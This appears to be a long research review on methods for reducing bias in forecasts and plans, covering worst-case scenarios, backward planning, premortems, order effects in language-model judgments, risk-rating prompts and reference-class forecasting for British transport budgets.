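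This is good evidence that people give a worst case much less weight than a best case, but weak evidence that describing both has no effect. Each group had about 33 students, and their predictions varied widely. The best-first group would have had to differ from the group without scenarios by roughly 1.7 days for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, while the average error was 1.1 days. Newby-Clark and colleagues reply that they found effects in later experiments of similar size, but those effects were larger relative to the variation between people.

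### Why people dismissed the worst case

One explanation is that worst cases seemed far-fetched. In the first experiment, students rated the plausibility of their own worst cases at 4.2 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for best cases and 8.6 for realistic accounts. Independent raters also found the worst cases less plausible.

To test this explanation, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 98 students to write a story about filing their tax returns. The story had to be either optimistic or pessimistic, and either plausible or implausible. After writing a plausible optimistic story, students expected to file 19.5 days before the deadline, compared with 11.9 days after an implausible one. After a pessimistic story, they expected to file 14.0 days early if it was plausible and 15.8 days early if it was implausible, which was not a significant difference. Describing a worst case therefore had little influence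 on students' predictions, even when they found it believable.

The experimenters then gave each story to another student, who predicted when its writer would file. These observers did respond to pessimism, predicting that the writer would file 21.6 days early after an optimistic story and 6.4 days early after a pessimistic one. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people dismiss bad scenarios about their own work because they want to finish early and believe they can overcome obstacles. For example, someone whose computer fails might expect to borrow a friend's. But the writers also knew more about their own habits than the observers did, so motivation may not explain the whole difference.

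Paying attention to the stories did not make the observers' predictions accurate. Among the returns with known filing dates, observers who read optimistic stories predicted filing 20.4 days early, when the writers filed 10.9 days early. Those who read pessimistic stories predicted filing 6.1 days early, when the writers filed 13.4 days early. The stories swayed the observers even though they knew that the experimenters had told the writers what kind of story to write.

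A language model forecasting someone else's project is more like the observer than the project's author. It has no assignment of its own to finish early, so it may be more likely to overreact to a vivid worst case than to dismiss it. These experiments tested only people, so they don't show whether this is true of models.

### Planning backwards from the finish

Changing how people plan may work better than adding a scenario. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) asked some people to start with the last step before the goal and work back to the present. Others planned forwards or received no instruction about direction. In four experiments, backward planners predicted finishing closer to the deadline. For example, when students imagined getting ready for a dinner date, backward planners left themselves 31 minutes to spare, compared with 43 and 45 minutes in the other groups.

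Only the fourth experiment compared predictions with what happened. People chose a real project due within two weeks, such as renovating a bathroom or writing a report, and 125 of them later reported when they had finished it.

| Days before the deadline | Backward planning | Forward planning | No set direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted completion | 2.82 | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| Actual completion | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
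| Average optimism | 0.18 | 1.93 | 1.21 |

Backward planning almost eliminated the average bias. In the table, backward planners predicted finishing only 0.18 days later than people who had no set direction, but actually finished 0.85 days earlier. Most of the difference in bias between these two groups came from their completion times, although Wiese and colleagues attribute the improvement to more realistic predictions. The earlier finish could be chance, or backward planning may have helped people do the work sooner.

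Predictions for individual projects may not have been much better, even though the bias was smaller. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 2.6 days with backward planning and 2.9 days with no set direction. Moving every prediction in the second group 1.21 days closer to the deadline would also have reduced its typical error to 2.6 days, so backward planning did no better on this measure than a uniform shift.

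The results also leave out 36 people who answered the follow-up but had not finished. Their predictions were probably among the most optimistic, so the true bias may have been larger in all three groups.

Wiese and colleagues suggest that working backwards disrupts people's picture of a project going smoothly and draws their attention to delays. Backward planners expected more obstacles in the two experiments with imaginary tasks, but not in the two with real projects. The evidence that backward planning changes predictions is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it does. Participants also planned before making any prediction, so the experiments don't show whether backward planning would change a date they had already given.

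### Asking for the low and high ends separately

When the forecast is a quantity, its extreme cases are the lowest and highest plausible values. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people to give such ranges for quantities like the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The ranges were much too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been given how much people knew.

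Asking for each end of the range separately helped. Instead of asking for one range that was 80% likely to contain the answer, the experimenters could ask for a value the answer was 90% likely to exceed, and then for one it was 90% likely to fall below. In one comparison, single ranges contained the answer 39% of the time and ranges built from separate bounds did so 57% of the time, when both should have reached 80%. Soll and Klayman suggest that each request prompts a new search for relevant knowledge, much as considering the opposite does.

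A better range doesn't guarantee a better single forecast. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) asked some people for a low value, a high value and their confidence in that range before their best estimate, and asked others for the best estimate first. The questions concerned percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Across three experiments with three kinds of question each, only one of the nine differences in accuracy was significant, so they advise scepticism about asking for the range first.

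The three experiments' results look more favourable when combined. All nine differences favoured giving the range first, and the average error in the three experiments was 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower, from about 22 points. The combined reduction is roughly 1.7 points, give or take 1 point. The method may have a small benefit that each experiment was too small to establish. The main doubt is that the experimenters kept 550 of the 1,312 people who completed the surveys, leaving out many who had failed attention checks or given inconsistent bounds.

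### What order and an early verdict do to a model

If a prompt asks for the best case first, the worst case is the last thing a model reads or writes before its final judgment. That position alone may affect the judgment. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, using six simplified Polish criminal cases. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read a charge, evidence of guilt and evidence of innocence, then rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers varied which evidence came last. In half of the trials, they also asked for a rating after the first set of evidence.

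Each model made 720 final ratings under the basic instructions, and the experimenters compared these with 715 ratings from an earlier study of legal professionals and laypeople. Each pair of figures below gives the average final rating of guilt when the evidence of innocence came last, then when the evidence of guilt came last.

| | Final rating only | Intermediate rating as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 → 4.77 | 4.24 → 6.04 |
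| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 → 5.02 | 4.75 → 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 → 5.38 | 4.00 → 5.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people all gave higher guilt ratings when the evidence of guilt came last, although the facts were the same. Asking for a rating partway through the evidence increased this effect of order from 1.23 to 1.80 points in GPT-4o, from 0.23 to 0.60 in GPT-5.2 and from 0.84 to 1.77 in people.

In both orders, GPT-4o also gave higher final ratings when it had already given an intermediate one. Bessis and colleagues can't say whether this came from judging guilt early or from answering twice. An unrelated question in the middle would help separate the two explanations.

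Instructions to the model did not solve the problem. The experimenters told it to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its answer. Asking for careful reasoning reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points but did not reliably change GPT-5.2's. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer increased its order effect by 0.39 points. The models had to reply with only a number, so these results may not apply when a model writes out its reasoning. Both models are also well behind current ones.

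By analogy, a risk assessment that puts the worst case last could end with a higher rating because of the order alone, and a provisional rating after the best case could raise it further. The effect might differ in a real test, where the model would write the scenarios itself. An experimenter should therefore run both orders in separate conversations. If the final rating rises only when the worst case comes last, its position is the likely cause. Averaging the ratings from the two orders would reduce this influence. Bessis and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the truth about each case, so their results can't show which order is more accurate.

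### Prompts that look for gaps

A worst case for a security plan often starts from something missing, such as computers nobody has listed or backups nobody has tested. *Avaliação de Risco usando Engenharia de Prompt em LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper on risk assessment by Labaki, Pinto and Miani, tested whether prompts about such gaps bring models closer to professional judgment. The models read an imaginary supplier's answers to 18 security questions and rated the risk in each from 0 to 10. In one answer, the supplier said that its software inventory covered 85% of its programs and that staff updated it by hand.

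Five models, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the answers under 16 prompts. Each combination ran five times, giving 7,200 ratings. The models' average rating under the original prompt was 1.95, compared with 3.87 from senior professionals and specialists. The best prompt told the models to treat vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as signs of risk. It reduced the average distance between the models' ratings and the senior ratings by 38.9%, from 1.92 to 1.18 points. Other prompts that made the models extract evidence and gaps before rating also did well. A prompt that asked for a first rating, a critical review and a revised rating brought no significant improvement (p = 0.14).

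The best prompt's gain looks almost exactly like a uniform shift. It raised the average rating by 0.75 points and reduced the average distance from the professionals' ratings by 0.74. Under the original prompt, the average distance was equal to the difference between the two overall averages, so the models' average rating was below the professionals' on virtually every question. Adding 0.75 to every original rating would therefore have reduced the distance to about 1.17, or slightly more if a few ratings had overshot the professionals'.

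Adding a constant to the models' ratings would also have preserved their ordering of the risks. The original ratings correlated at 0.81 with the senior ratings, but the best prompt lowered this to 0.66. The prompt brought the overall level of the models' ratings closer to that of the senior ratings, but it made the models worse at distinguishing the risks professionals considered high from those they considered low.

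This can happen because almost every security questionnaire contains gaps. A prompt that counts each gap as a risk will tend to raise the ratings of careful and careless suppliers alike. The experiment included only one supplier, so it could not show whether the prompt raised a careless supplier's ratings more. Averages can also be misleading. Another prompt, which made the models rank the risks before rating them, raised their average rating to 3.19, close to the 3.12 given by the less experienced professionals, but their ratings on individual questions ended up further from that group's than before.

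Even a close match on every question would only show agreement with the human raters. The supplier was imaginary, so no later break-in could show whether 2 or 4 was the better rating. Labaki and colleagues describe the human ratings as a practical reference rather than the truth. The senior professionals rated the risks 0.75 points higher on average than their less experienced colleagues did. They may have noticed more dangers or been too cautious. If they were too cautious, a prompt that moved a model's ratings closer to theirs could make the model less accurate.

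### Making the strongest case first

Asking for the strongest argument in favour of a plan is meant to prevent a different mistake, rejecting the plan for superficial faults. Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach, which they call steelmanning, in *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*. A steelman is the strongest fair version of an opponent's argument, as opposed to a straw man, a weak version that is easy to attack. The model first restates the plan without its typing errors and clumsy wording, then examines its assumptions, evidence and risks.

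One example is a company board deciding whether to spend $5 million on a three-year expansion. Suppose the plan doesn't explain how the company will hire enough staff. A model asked for the strongest version of the plan may invent a hiring schedule and then conclude that the staffing risk is under control. If it does, it has approved a version that nobody proposed, and its review omits the gap the board most needed to know about.

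If a model forecasting whether a drug will be approved is asked for the strongest case for approval, it might raise its forecast because it assumes the company will supply a missing safety study. The assumption may be reasonable, but the forecast should include the chance that the company never supplies the study.

Loweimi and colleagues suggest asking the model for the strongest version of the plan that the text supports, with any repairs listed separately. The reader can then see which strengths belong to the plan and which the model added. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test it. A useful test would be to give models plans with known gaps and count how often the final review reports each gap, with and without the request for the strongest case.

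A favourable argument may add little when the judge already favours the plan, just as supporting reasons did not help people in the quiz experiments by Koriat and colleagues. The strongest case is therefore probably most useful to a judge inclined to reject the plan, while one who already likes it needs to search seriously for faults. Loweimi and colleagues recommend following the strongest case with an account of how the plan failed, so that the criticism addresses the plan's real weaknesses instead of its poor wording.

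## Imagining that the plan or forecast has failed

The account of failure that Loweimi and colleagues recommend comes from an exercise called the premortem. Before work on a plan begins, people assume that it has failed and explain what went wrong. Someone who gives a drug an 80% chance of approval would imagine that the year is over, the regulator has rejected the drug, and a colleague is asking why.

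### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the exercise for a team that is about to begin a project:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
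4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one new reason, and they continue until the list is complete.
5. The project manager reviews the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, the leader asks why the plan failed, rather than what might go wrong as in an ordinary review, so nobody can answer that the plan is fine. Klein also wants to make it safe for people with doubts to speak up. In one session about software for planning military air campaigns, a team member who had kept quiet during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

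In that case, the team already had the knowledge it needed. A forecaster working alone, or a language model, has no colleague who might be keeping quiet about a problem, so neither can get this part of the benefit. Klein's examples are also success stories without a comparison group. None of the five steps involves estimating a probability. The steps are meant to improve a plan, but someone forecasting a drug's approval can't add a missing trial to the application.

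### What the 30% figure measured

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which he says found that people became 30% better at finding the correct reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had already happened. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not show this. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons.

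Someone who would have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen, and the extra three could be serious dangers or padding. Explaining an outcome tends to make it seem more likely, so a long list of weak reasons for a refusal might lower the forecast more than it should.

### Whether premortems find real risks

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) did assess quality, in an experiment that Collins describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and the premortem teams identified significantly more risks that scored highly on both.

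The scenario came from a real case in which the people responsible had missed some potentially catastrophic risks. The premortem teams were also better at identifying those risks. This comparison tests the lists against history as well as expert opinion, but it involved only one project and about 20 teams. Counting the real risks each team found also favours whichever method produces more suggestions. A project manager may find a list of one real danger and ten false ones useful, because the team can guard against them all. The same list could easily mislead a forecaster, who has to decide how likely failure is.

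*Premortem light* reports a field experiment in which teams carried out the plans they had reviewed. About 50 Army cadets worked on six timed exercises that required planning. Each team used a short version of the premortem for half of the exercises and its usual method, a standard military review, for the other half. With the premortem, teams made significantly fewer errors and fixated less while solving problems, and they took no longer overall. The premortem therefore did better than another kind of second look, which is good evidence that it improved the plans. The experiment did not test whether the cadets became better at judging their chances of success.

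Researchers at Michigan Technological University also compared the premortem with describing a worst case. In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations used one of the two methods to review their own group's plan for an engineering task. The methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, but drew attention to different kinds of problem. In another experiment, 82 people reviewed a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. Assuming that failure is certain may add less when people know the plan well, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

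Organisations that use premortems report good results. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and credited the method with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks. This finding is the opinion of practitioners, and the review did not test forecasts.

### Effects on confidence

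Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed (a premortem) lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The students then wrote solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

The recovery makes sense if the solutions become part of the plan. A forecaster usually can't control whether they do, so thinking about solutions could raise the forecast for no good reason. It would be safer to record the new probability before discussing how to prevent the failure.

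In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott came close to testing a second pass with a resampling control. They asked 53 students to imagine an email saying that, after a possible security breach, they had five days to change their university password. The students rated their confidence in this plan from 0 to 100. They then imagined that the plan had failed, imagined that it had succeeded, or did an unrelated task, and rated their confidence again.

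Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024), and only that group differed from the students who did the unrelated task. The premortem changed ratings more than asking again did. But the email was imaginary, so no outcome could show whether the lower ratings were more accurate. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between doing the premortem alone and in a group. This is mildly encouraging for people who work alone, but an experiment this small could have missed a substantial difference.

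In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) tested 2,345 people in three studies and a pilot. People predicted basketball playoffs (937 people), made fantasy football predictions (708), set a health goal (615) or tried to solve anagrams (85). After making a prediction or setting a goal, some imagined failing and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined success, imagined an outcome that could be good or bad, or did nothing. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating their prediction.

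Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because imagining success could have raised confidence. People who imagined failure also gave more reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to take action.

Gandhi and colleagues interpret blaming outside causes as self-serving and advise caution about using premortems. The finding matters most when people can influence the result. Someone who blames the weather for missing a fitness goal may see no reason to change their habits. But people predicting basketball games don't control the results, and their forecasts should account for outside causes such as injuries.

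The lack of action is more worrying for forecasters. Updating the prediction counted as an action, so people became less confident without becoming more likely to revise or research their predictions. Gandhi and colleagues report no accuracy scores, even though the games had real results. Comparing the predictions from before and after the premortem with those results would show whether the exercise made them more accurate.

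### When lower confidence is an improvement

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes calibration as the test for methods of reducing bias. People who say they are 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time, and both overconfidence and underconfidence count as errors. By this standard, a fall in confidence is an improvement only if people had been overconfident.

The Brier score shows how large the fall should be. If forecasts are too high by an average of o, and a premortem lowers every one of them by d, the score changes by

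d² − 2od

Suppose a group's forecasts average 80%, but only 70% of the events happen. Its overconfidence is 10 points, so o is 0.10.

| Fall in every forecast | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| 5 points | −0.0075 |
| 10 points | −0.0100 |
| 20 points | 0 |
| 30 points | +0.0300 |

Lowering confidence improves forecasts most when the drop equals the overconfidence. A larger drop improves them less, and a drop of more than twice the overconfidence makes them worse than the originals. If forecasts were overconfident by 10 points, listing pros and cons would bring the largest possible gain if it lowered them by 10, while a premortem that lowered them by 20 would bring none. The doubled effect that Veinott and colleagues found is therefore not necessarily an advantage.

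Even the best result in the table only lowered confidence uniformly, which the group could have done by subtracting 10 points from every estimate. A premortem would add insight into particular cases only if it lowered confidence more for plans that later fail than for plans that succeed.

A premortem on a plan lowers people's confidence because they imagine that the event they hoped for did not happen. A premortem on a forecast can instead raise the estimate, because a forecast fails when the less likely outcome occurs. If a forecaster gave the drug only a 20% chance of approval, they would have to explain why it was approved, which would tend to raise their forecast. Over many questions, premortems would probably move forecasts towards 50%.

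This would help a forecaster whose probabilities are too extreme and hurt one whose probabilities are too cautious, such as the system in *AIA Forecaster*. A prompt can avoid pushing the forecast in one direction by asking for both a success story and a failure story. The prompt labelled "premortem" in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) asks for both.

### Failure lists from language models

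Looking for failures in advance can improve what a model writes. In *SIMMER* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote plans for 100 simulated tasks. Prompting it to foresee failures before planning reduced failures by an average of 1.48 per plan (95% interval 1.02 to 1.97). Irreversible failures, which had averaged 0.55 per plan, fell by 0.18. In *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), models listed possible harms and their consequences before answering, which made their responses up to 32% less harmful than when they answered directly.

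These methods resemble Klein's original use of the premortem, because the model can still change the plan or answer. They don't show that imagining failure would improve a probability the model has already given. The failure list would improve that probability only if it drew attention to something important that the forecast had missed or misjudged.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict which questions their forecasts will depend on. They define a crux as a factual question that a model's repeated forecasts disagree on and whose answer could change the conclusion. They collected nine forecasts for each of 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, and about 30 for each of 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

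A model compared the forecasts in pairs and extracted the cruxes, meaning the facts on which they disagreed. Another list of cruxes came from a model that predicted them without being shown any of the forecasts. The researchers took 25 cruxes from each list, used an automated system to group those about the same fact, and calculated the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. For comparison, they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux had come from. They also repeated the test with cruxes extracted from a single forecast.

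| Source of the first list | Basketball, overlap | Basketball, after shuffling | Metaculus, overlap | Metaculus, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| One completed forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes matched the real disagreements less often than chance, as measured by shuffling. Shuffling shows how much two lists would overlap if both came from the same pool, so a result below that level means the lists were about different things. It doesn't mean random questions would have done better.

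For the Iowa State-Kentucky game, for example, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but one real disagreement was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The predicting model had read all the scouting reports behind the basketball forecasts, so missing information can't explain the mismatch there. It may explain part of the mismatch on Metaculus, where the predicting model saw only the question while the forecasting model searched the web.

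Vague wording does not fully explain the low overlap either. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes about the basketball games, the share of cruxes that stated a value, such as a team's turnover rate, rose from 32% to 97%, but the overlap stayed at about 17%, the same as when they reran the original prompt.

One of the 11 prompts for the Metaculus events was a two-sided premortem. The model had to imagine that the consensus forecast had proved much too high, then much too low, and derive cruxes from the two stories. Reber and colleagues pooled the premortem answers with those from the other ten prompts, so the premortem has no separate score. They didn't ask for a new forecast afterwards, so their results don't show whether a premortem improves a second forecast. The results do suggest that a model's list of failure causes can look sensible and still miss the facts on which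 its forecasts vary.

Even then, the list could be useful. A premortem should find dangers that every forecast overlooks, but these cause no disagreement, so they can't appear among the real cruxes. The overlap measure also gives trivial and decisive cruxes the same weight, and the researchers checked their automated matching against another language model, not people. When they drew a second set of predicted cruxes, the Metaculus gap changed by about ten points, but the overlap stayed below the shuffled level.

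The better results from a single completed forecast suggest that a model could make its forecast first, then use its reasoning to explain which assumption had failed. Running several forecasts would reveal more of the disputed facts. Reber and colleagues estimate that comparing all 36 pairs of forecasts for a basketball game cost between 6 and 8 cents, not counting the forecasts themselves.

### Telling the future as a story

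A premortem involves telling a story from the future, and this format may itself affect a model's accuracy. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models the same questions and news summaries with two prompts. In the direct prompt, Lu told the model to consider factors that could move the forecast up or down, then give a range and a final probability. In the narrative prompt, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event.

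The narrative prompt stated that the experts are never wrong. Without that statement, models sometimes wrote a scene in which the two men regretted a bad forecast, which is close to what a premortem involves. Each model answered five times under each prompt, and Lu scored the median forecast. The main test used 334 questions. A second used 130, with news collected on the day each question opened. The table shows Brier scores for half of the models, where lower is better.

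| | Main test, direct → story | Second test, direct → story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 → 0.199 | 0.138 → 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 → 0.184 | 0.158 → 0.169 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 → 0.194 | 0.177 → 0.213 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 → 0.235 | 0.180 → 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 → 0.269 | 0.184 → 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 → 0.187 | 0.193 → 0.190 |

With the story prompt, 11 of the 12 models scored worse in the main test and 10 of 12 scored worse in the second. Qwen3-235B scored slightly better both times, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Two Claude models given the story prompt assigned probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time, and this lower confidence made their forecasts less accurate.

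These results give a reason to doubt that setting a story after the event is enough to improve a forecast. They don't show what a failure story would do, because the script did not have to describe a failure and the models had no earlier forecast to revise. The story prompt also added fictional dialogue and infallible experts, and it replaced instructions to weigh the factors on each side. Any of these changes could have caused the loss. All 12 models are now well behind the best systems.

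## Starting again from how often similar cases happen

In a premortem, the forecaster imagines how this particular drug could be refused. The forecaster could instead set the details aside and ask how often regulators approve drugs like it. Suppose they approved 60% of similar applications. The forecaster may not have considered that rate when making the first forecast of 80%.

Starting again from how often similar cases happen differs from reflection because it can add a fact that the first judgment did not use. Objections and imagined failures come from the same person or model that made the first forecast, but a frequency from real records can provide the outside sign of error that Tao and colleagues found missing from reflection.

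### The inside and outside views

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case itself, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as the sales of other novels. Forecasting from the details of the case is now called taking the inside view, and starting from the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view.

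Kahneman and Tversky think people rely too much on the inside view, even when they have little information about the particular case. They use this to explain the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite experience of earlier delays. A late delivery, a strike or bad weather is enough to delay a building's opening. If ten such problems are independent and each has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Planners who consider each problem separately may dismiss them all. Adding a safety margin rarely corrects the error, because the new estimate stays too close to the original.

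Someone taking the outside view asks how long similar projects usually take, so they don't need to predict what will go wrong. The record of past projects already includes the effects of strikes, storms, and problems that nobody would have thought to list in a premortem.

The wording of a question can affect whether people focus on the details of the case or on similar past cases. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop tends to add up the costs of its parts. If the question is instead by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget, the same expert is more likely to think of earlier projects that overspent.

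### From past cases to a forecast

Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Kahneman and Tversky describe five steps:

1. Choose a class of similar cases.
2. Find the distribution of their outcomes, including the average and the spread.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the present case.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind predict outcomes.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and move it further if such estimates predict poorly.

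The last step follows a formula, in which ρ is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

The forecast is the class average if estimates have no predictive value (ρ = 0) and the intuitive estimate if they predict perfectly (ρ = 1). In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. The editor believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. They convert this into a rough correlation of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1), for a forecast of 8,800 copies.

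Project costs show how the full distribution helps. Suppose a city plans a tram line with an estimated cost of £100 million. It finds 20 completed lines and compares their final costs, adjusted for inflation, with the estimates at approval. The overruns, from lowest to highest, were:

−10%, −5%, 0%, 0%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 60%, 80%, 115%

Four of the 20 lines cost no more than estimated, so the base rate for staying within £100 million is 20%. The median overrun is 20%, and a few very large overruns raise the average to 26%. Sixteen lines cost no more than 40% above their estimates. If the new line is typical, a budget of £120 million has roughly an even chance of being enough, and £140 million has about an 80% chance.

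The engineers may object that their line is better prepared than most. Suppose they rank it among the best fifth of such plans. The best fifth of the outcomes had no overrun, so their intuitive estimate is 0%. If earlier rankings of this kind had a correlation of 0.3 with actual overruns, the forecast becomes

26% + 0.3 × (0% − 26%) = 18%

The expected cost is therefore about £118 million. The engineers' knowledge justifies taking £8 million off the class average of £126 million, but not the whole £26 million. It also barely narrows the range of likely costs. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, or 95% as wide when the correlation ρ is 0.3.

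For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster can adjust the odds instead. An approval rate of 60% means odds of 3 to 2. Suppose the drug did well in an unusually large trial, and such results are twice as common among approved drugs as among refused ones. The odds double to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. To justify the original 80%, the evidence would have to be about 2.7 times as common among approved drugs as among refused ones.

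Kahneman and Tversky presented the procedure as a suggestion and said nobody had evaluated it systematically. Since then, the best-known use of the outside view has been in public construction.

### British transport budgets

In 2003, the British Treasury made reference-class forecasting mandatory for large public projects. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, Flyvbjerg (2004) grouped completed projects by type and measured how far each had exceeded its budget to work out how much the Department for Transport should add to its cost estimates. Planners of a £100 million motorway would add 15% if they accepted an even chance of overspending, or 32% if they wanted that chance below 20%.

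Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) repeated the exercise with many more projects. The table lists the 2004 uplifts, then the 2020 uplifts for projects at the final approval stage.

| Type of project | Projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 → 977 | 15% → 16% | 32% → 47% |
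| Rail | 46 → 355 | 40% → 19% | 57% → 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 → 117 | 23% → 20% | 55% → 62% |

The 50% uplift for rail fell by more than half, so the estimate from a class of 46 projects had not been stable. The 80% uplift for roads rose by almost half.

To see what happened after the rule came in, Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier review of large public projects. 62% of them finished within budgets meant to give each project a 50% chance of doing so. In the United States, where planners relied on simulations of each project's costs, 53% of 68 projects finished within budgets meant to give them a 70% chance.

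The fall from 38% to 5% exaggerates the benefit. The earlier review covered 50 public projects of many kinds, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. In the 2020 data, British road projects cost an average of 20% more than their original estimates. Adding 15% to every estimate would reduce that overrun to about 4% (1.20/1.15), close to the 4.7% that Park found for the 35 roads, so the improvement is about what a uniform increase would produce. A department that funds many roads still benefits, because its total budget is nearly accurate. But individual roads ranged from 31% under budget to 176% over, so the uplift did little to show which projects would go wrong.

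Park's sample also leaves out cancelled and unfinished projects, which probably include some of the worst. And if the true chance of staying within budget were 50%, a result of 62% or better would still occur about one time in ten. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* does provide some support, reporting that final costs exceeded estimates by an average of only 7% once the estimates included uplifts and contingencies.

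A more demanding test would compare the distribution predicted in 2004 with the costs of later projects. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) called for this comparison in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, their review of the 2020 figures. They also wanted Oxford Global Projects to build the classes from some projects and test them on others. Even then, a larger budget could complicate the test by changing the outcome. Flyvbjerg warned that managers who know extra money is available may control costs less tightly, so a generous forecast can help cause the high costs it predicts.

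Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference-class forecasting with its main alternatives on real projects. These included Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the cost and length of each task at random many times to produce a range of totals, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and finishing date from the work done so far. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. This is better evidence than a fall in overruns, because it compares methods on the same outcomes. However, the forecasts were retrospective, so the comparison can't show how well the method works when planners have a reason to choose a flattering class because they want a project approved.

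### Training forecasters to use comparison classes

The largest experiment on predicting world events came from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The team randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training or none, then had them forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date.

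The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider reference classes, average several estimates, extend past trends and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Mellers and colleagues used a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, but the scores here are halved to match the usual 0-to-1 scale for questions with two outcomes. Among first-year forecasters who worked alone, forecasts made in a question's first week averaged 0.22 without training and 0.20 with it. In the last week, the averages were 0.155 and 0.145.

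*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training for four years. Compared with no training, it improved Brier scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. Because participants were randomly assigned and their forecasts were scored against real outcomes, this is strong evidence that the training as a whole worked. It is much less clear how much of the gain came from base rates.

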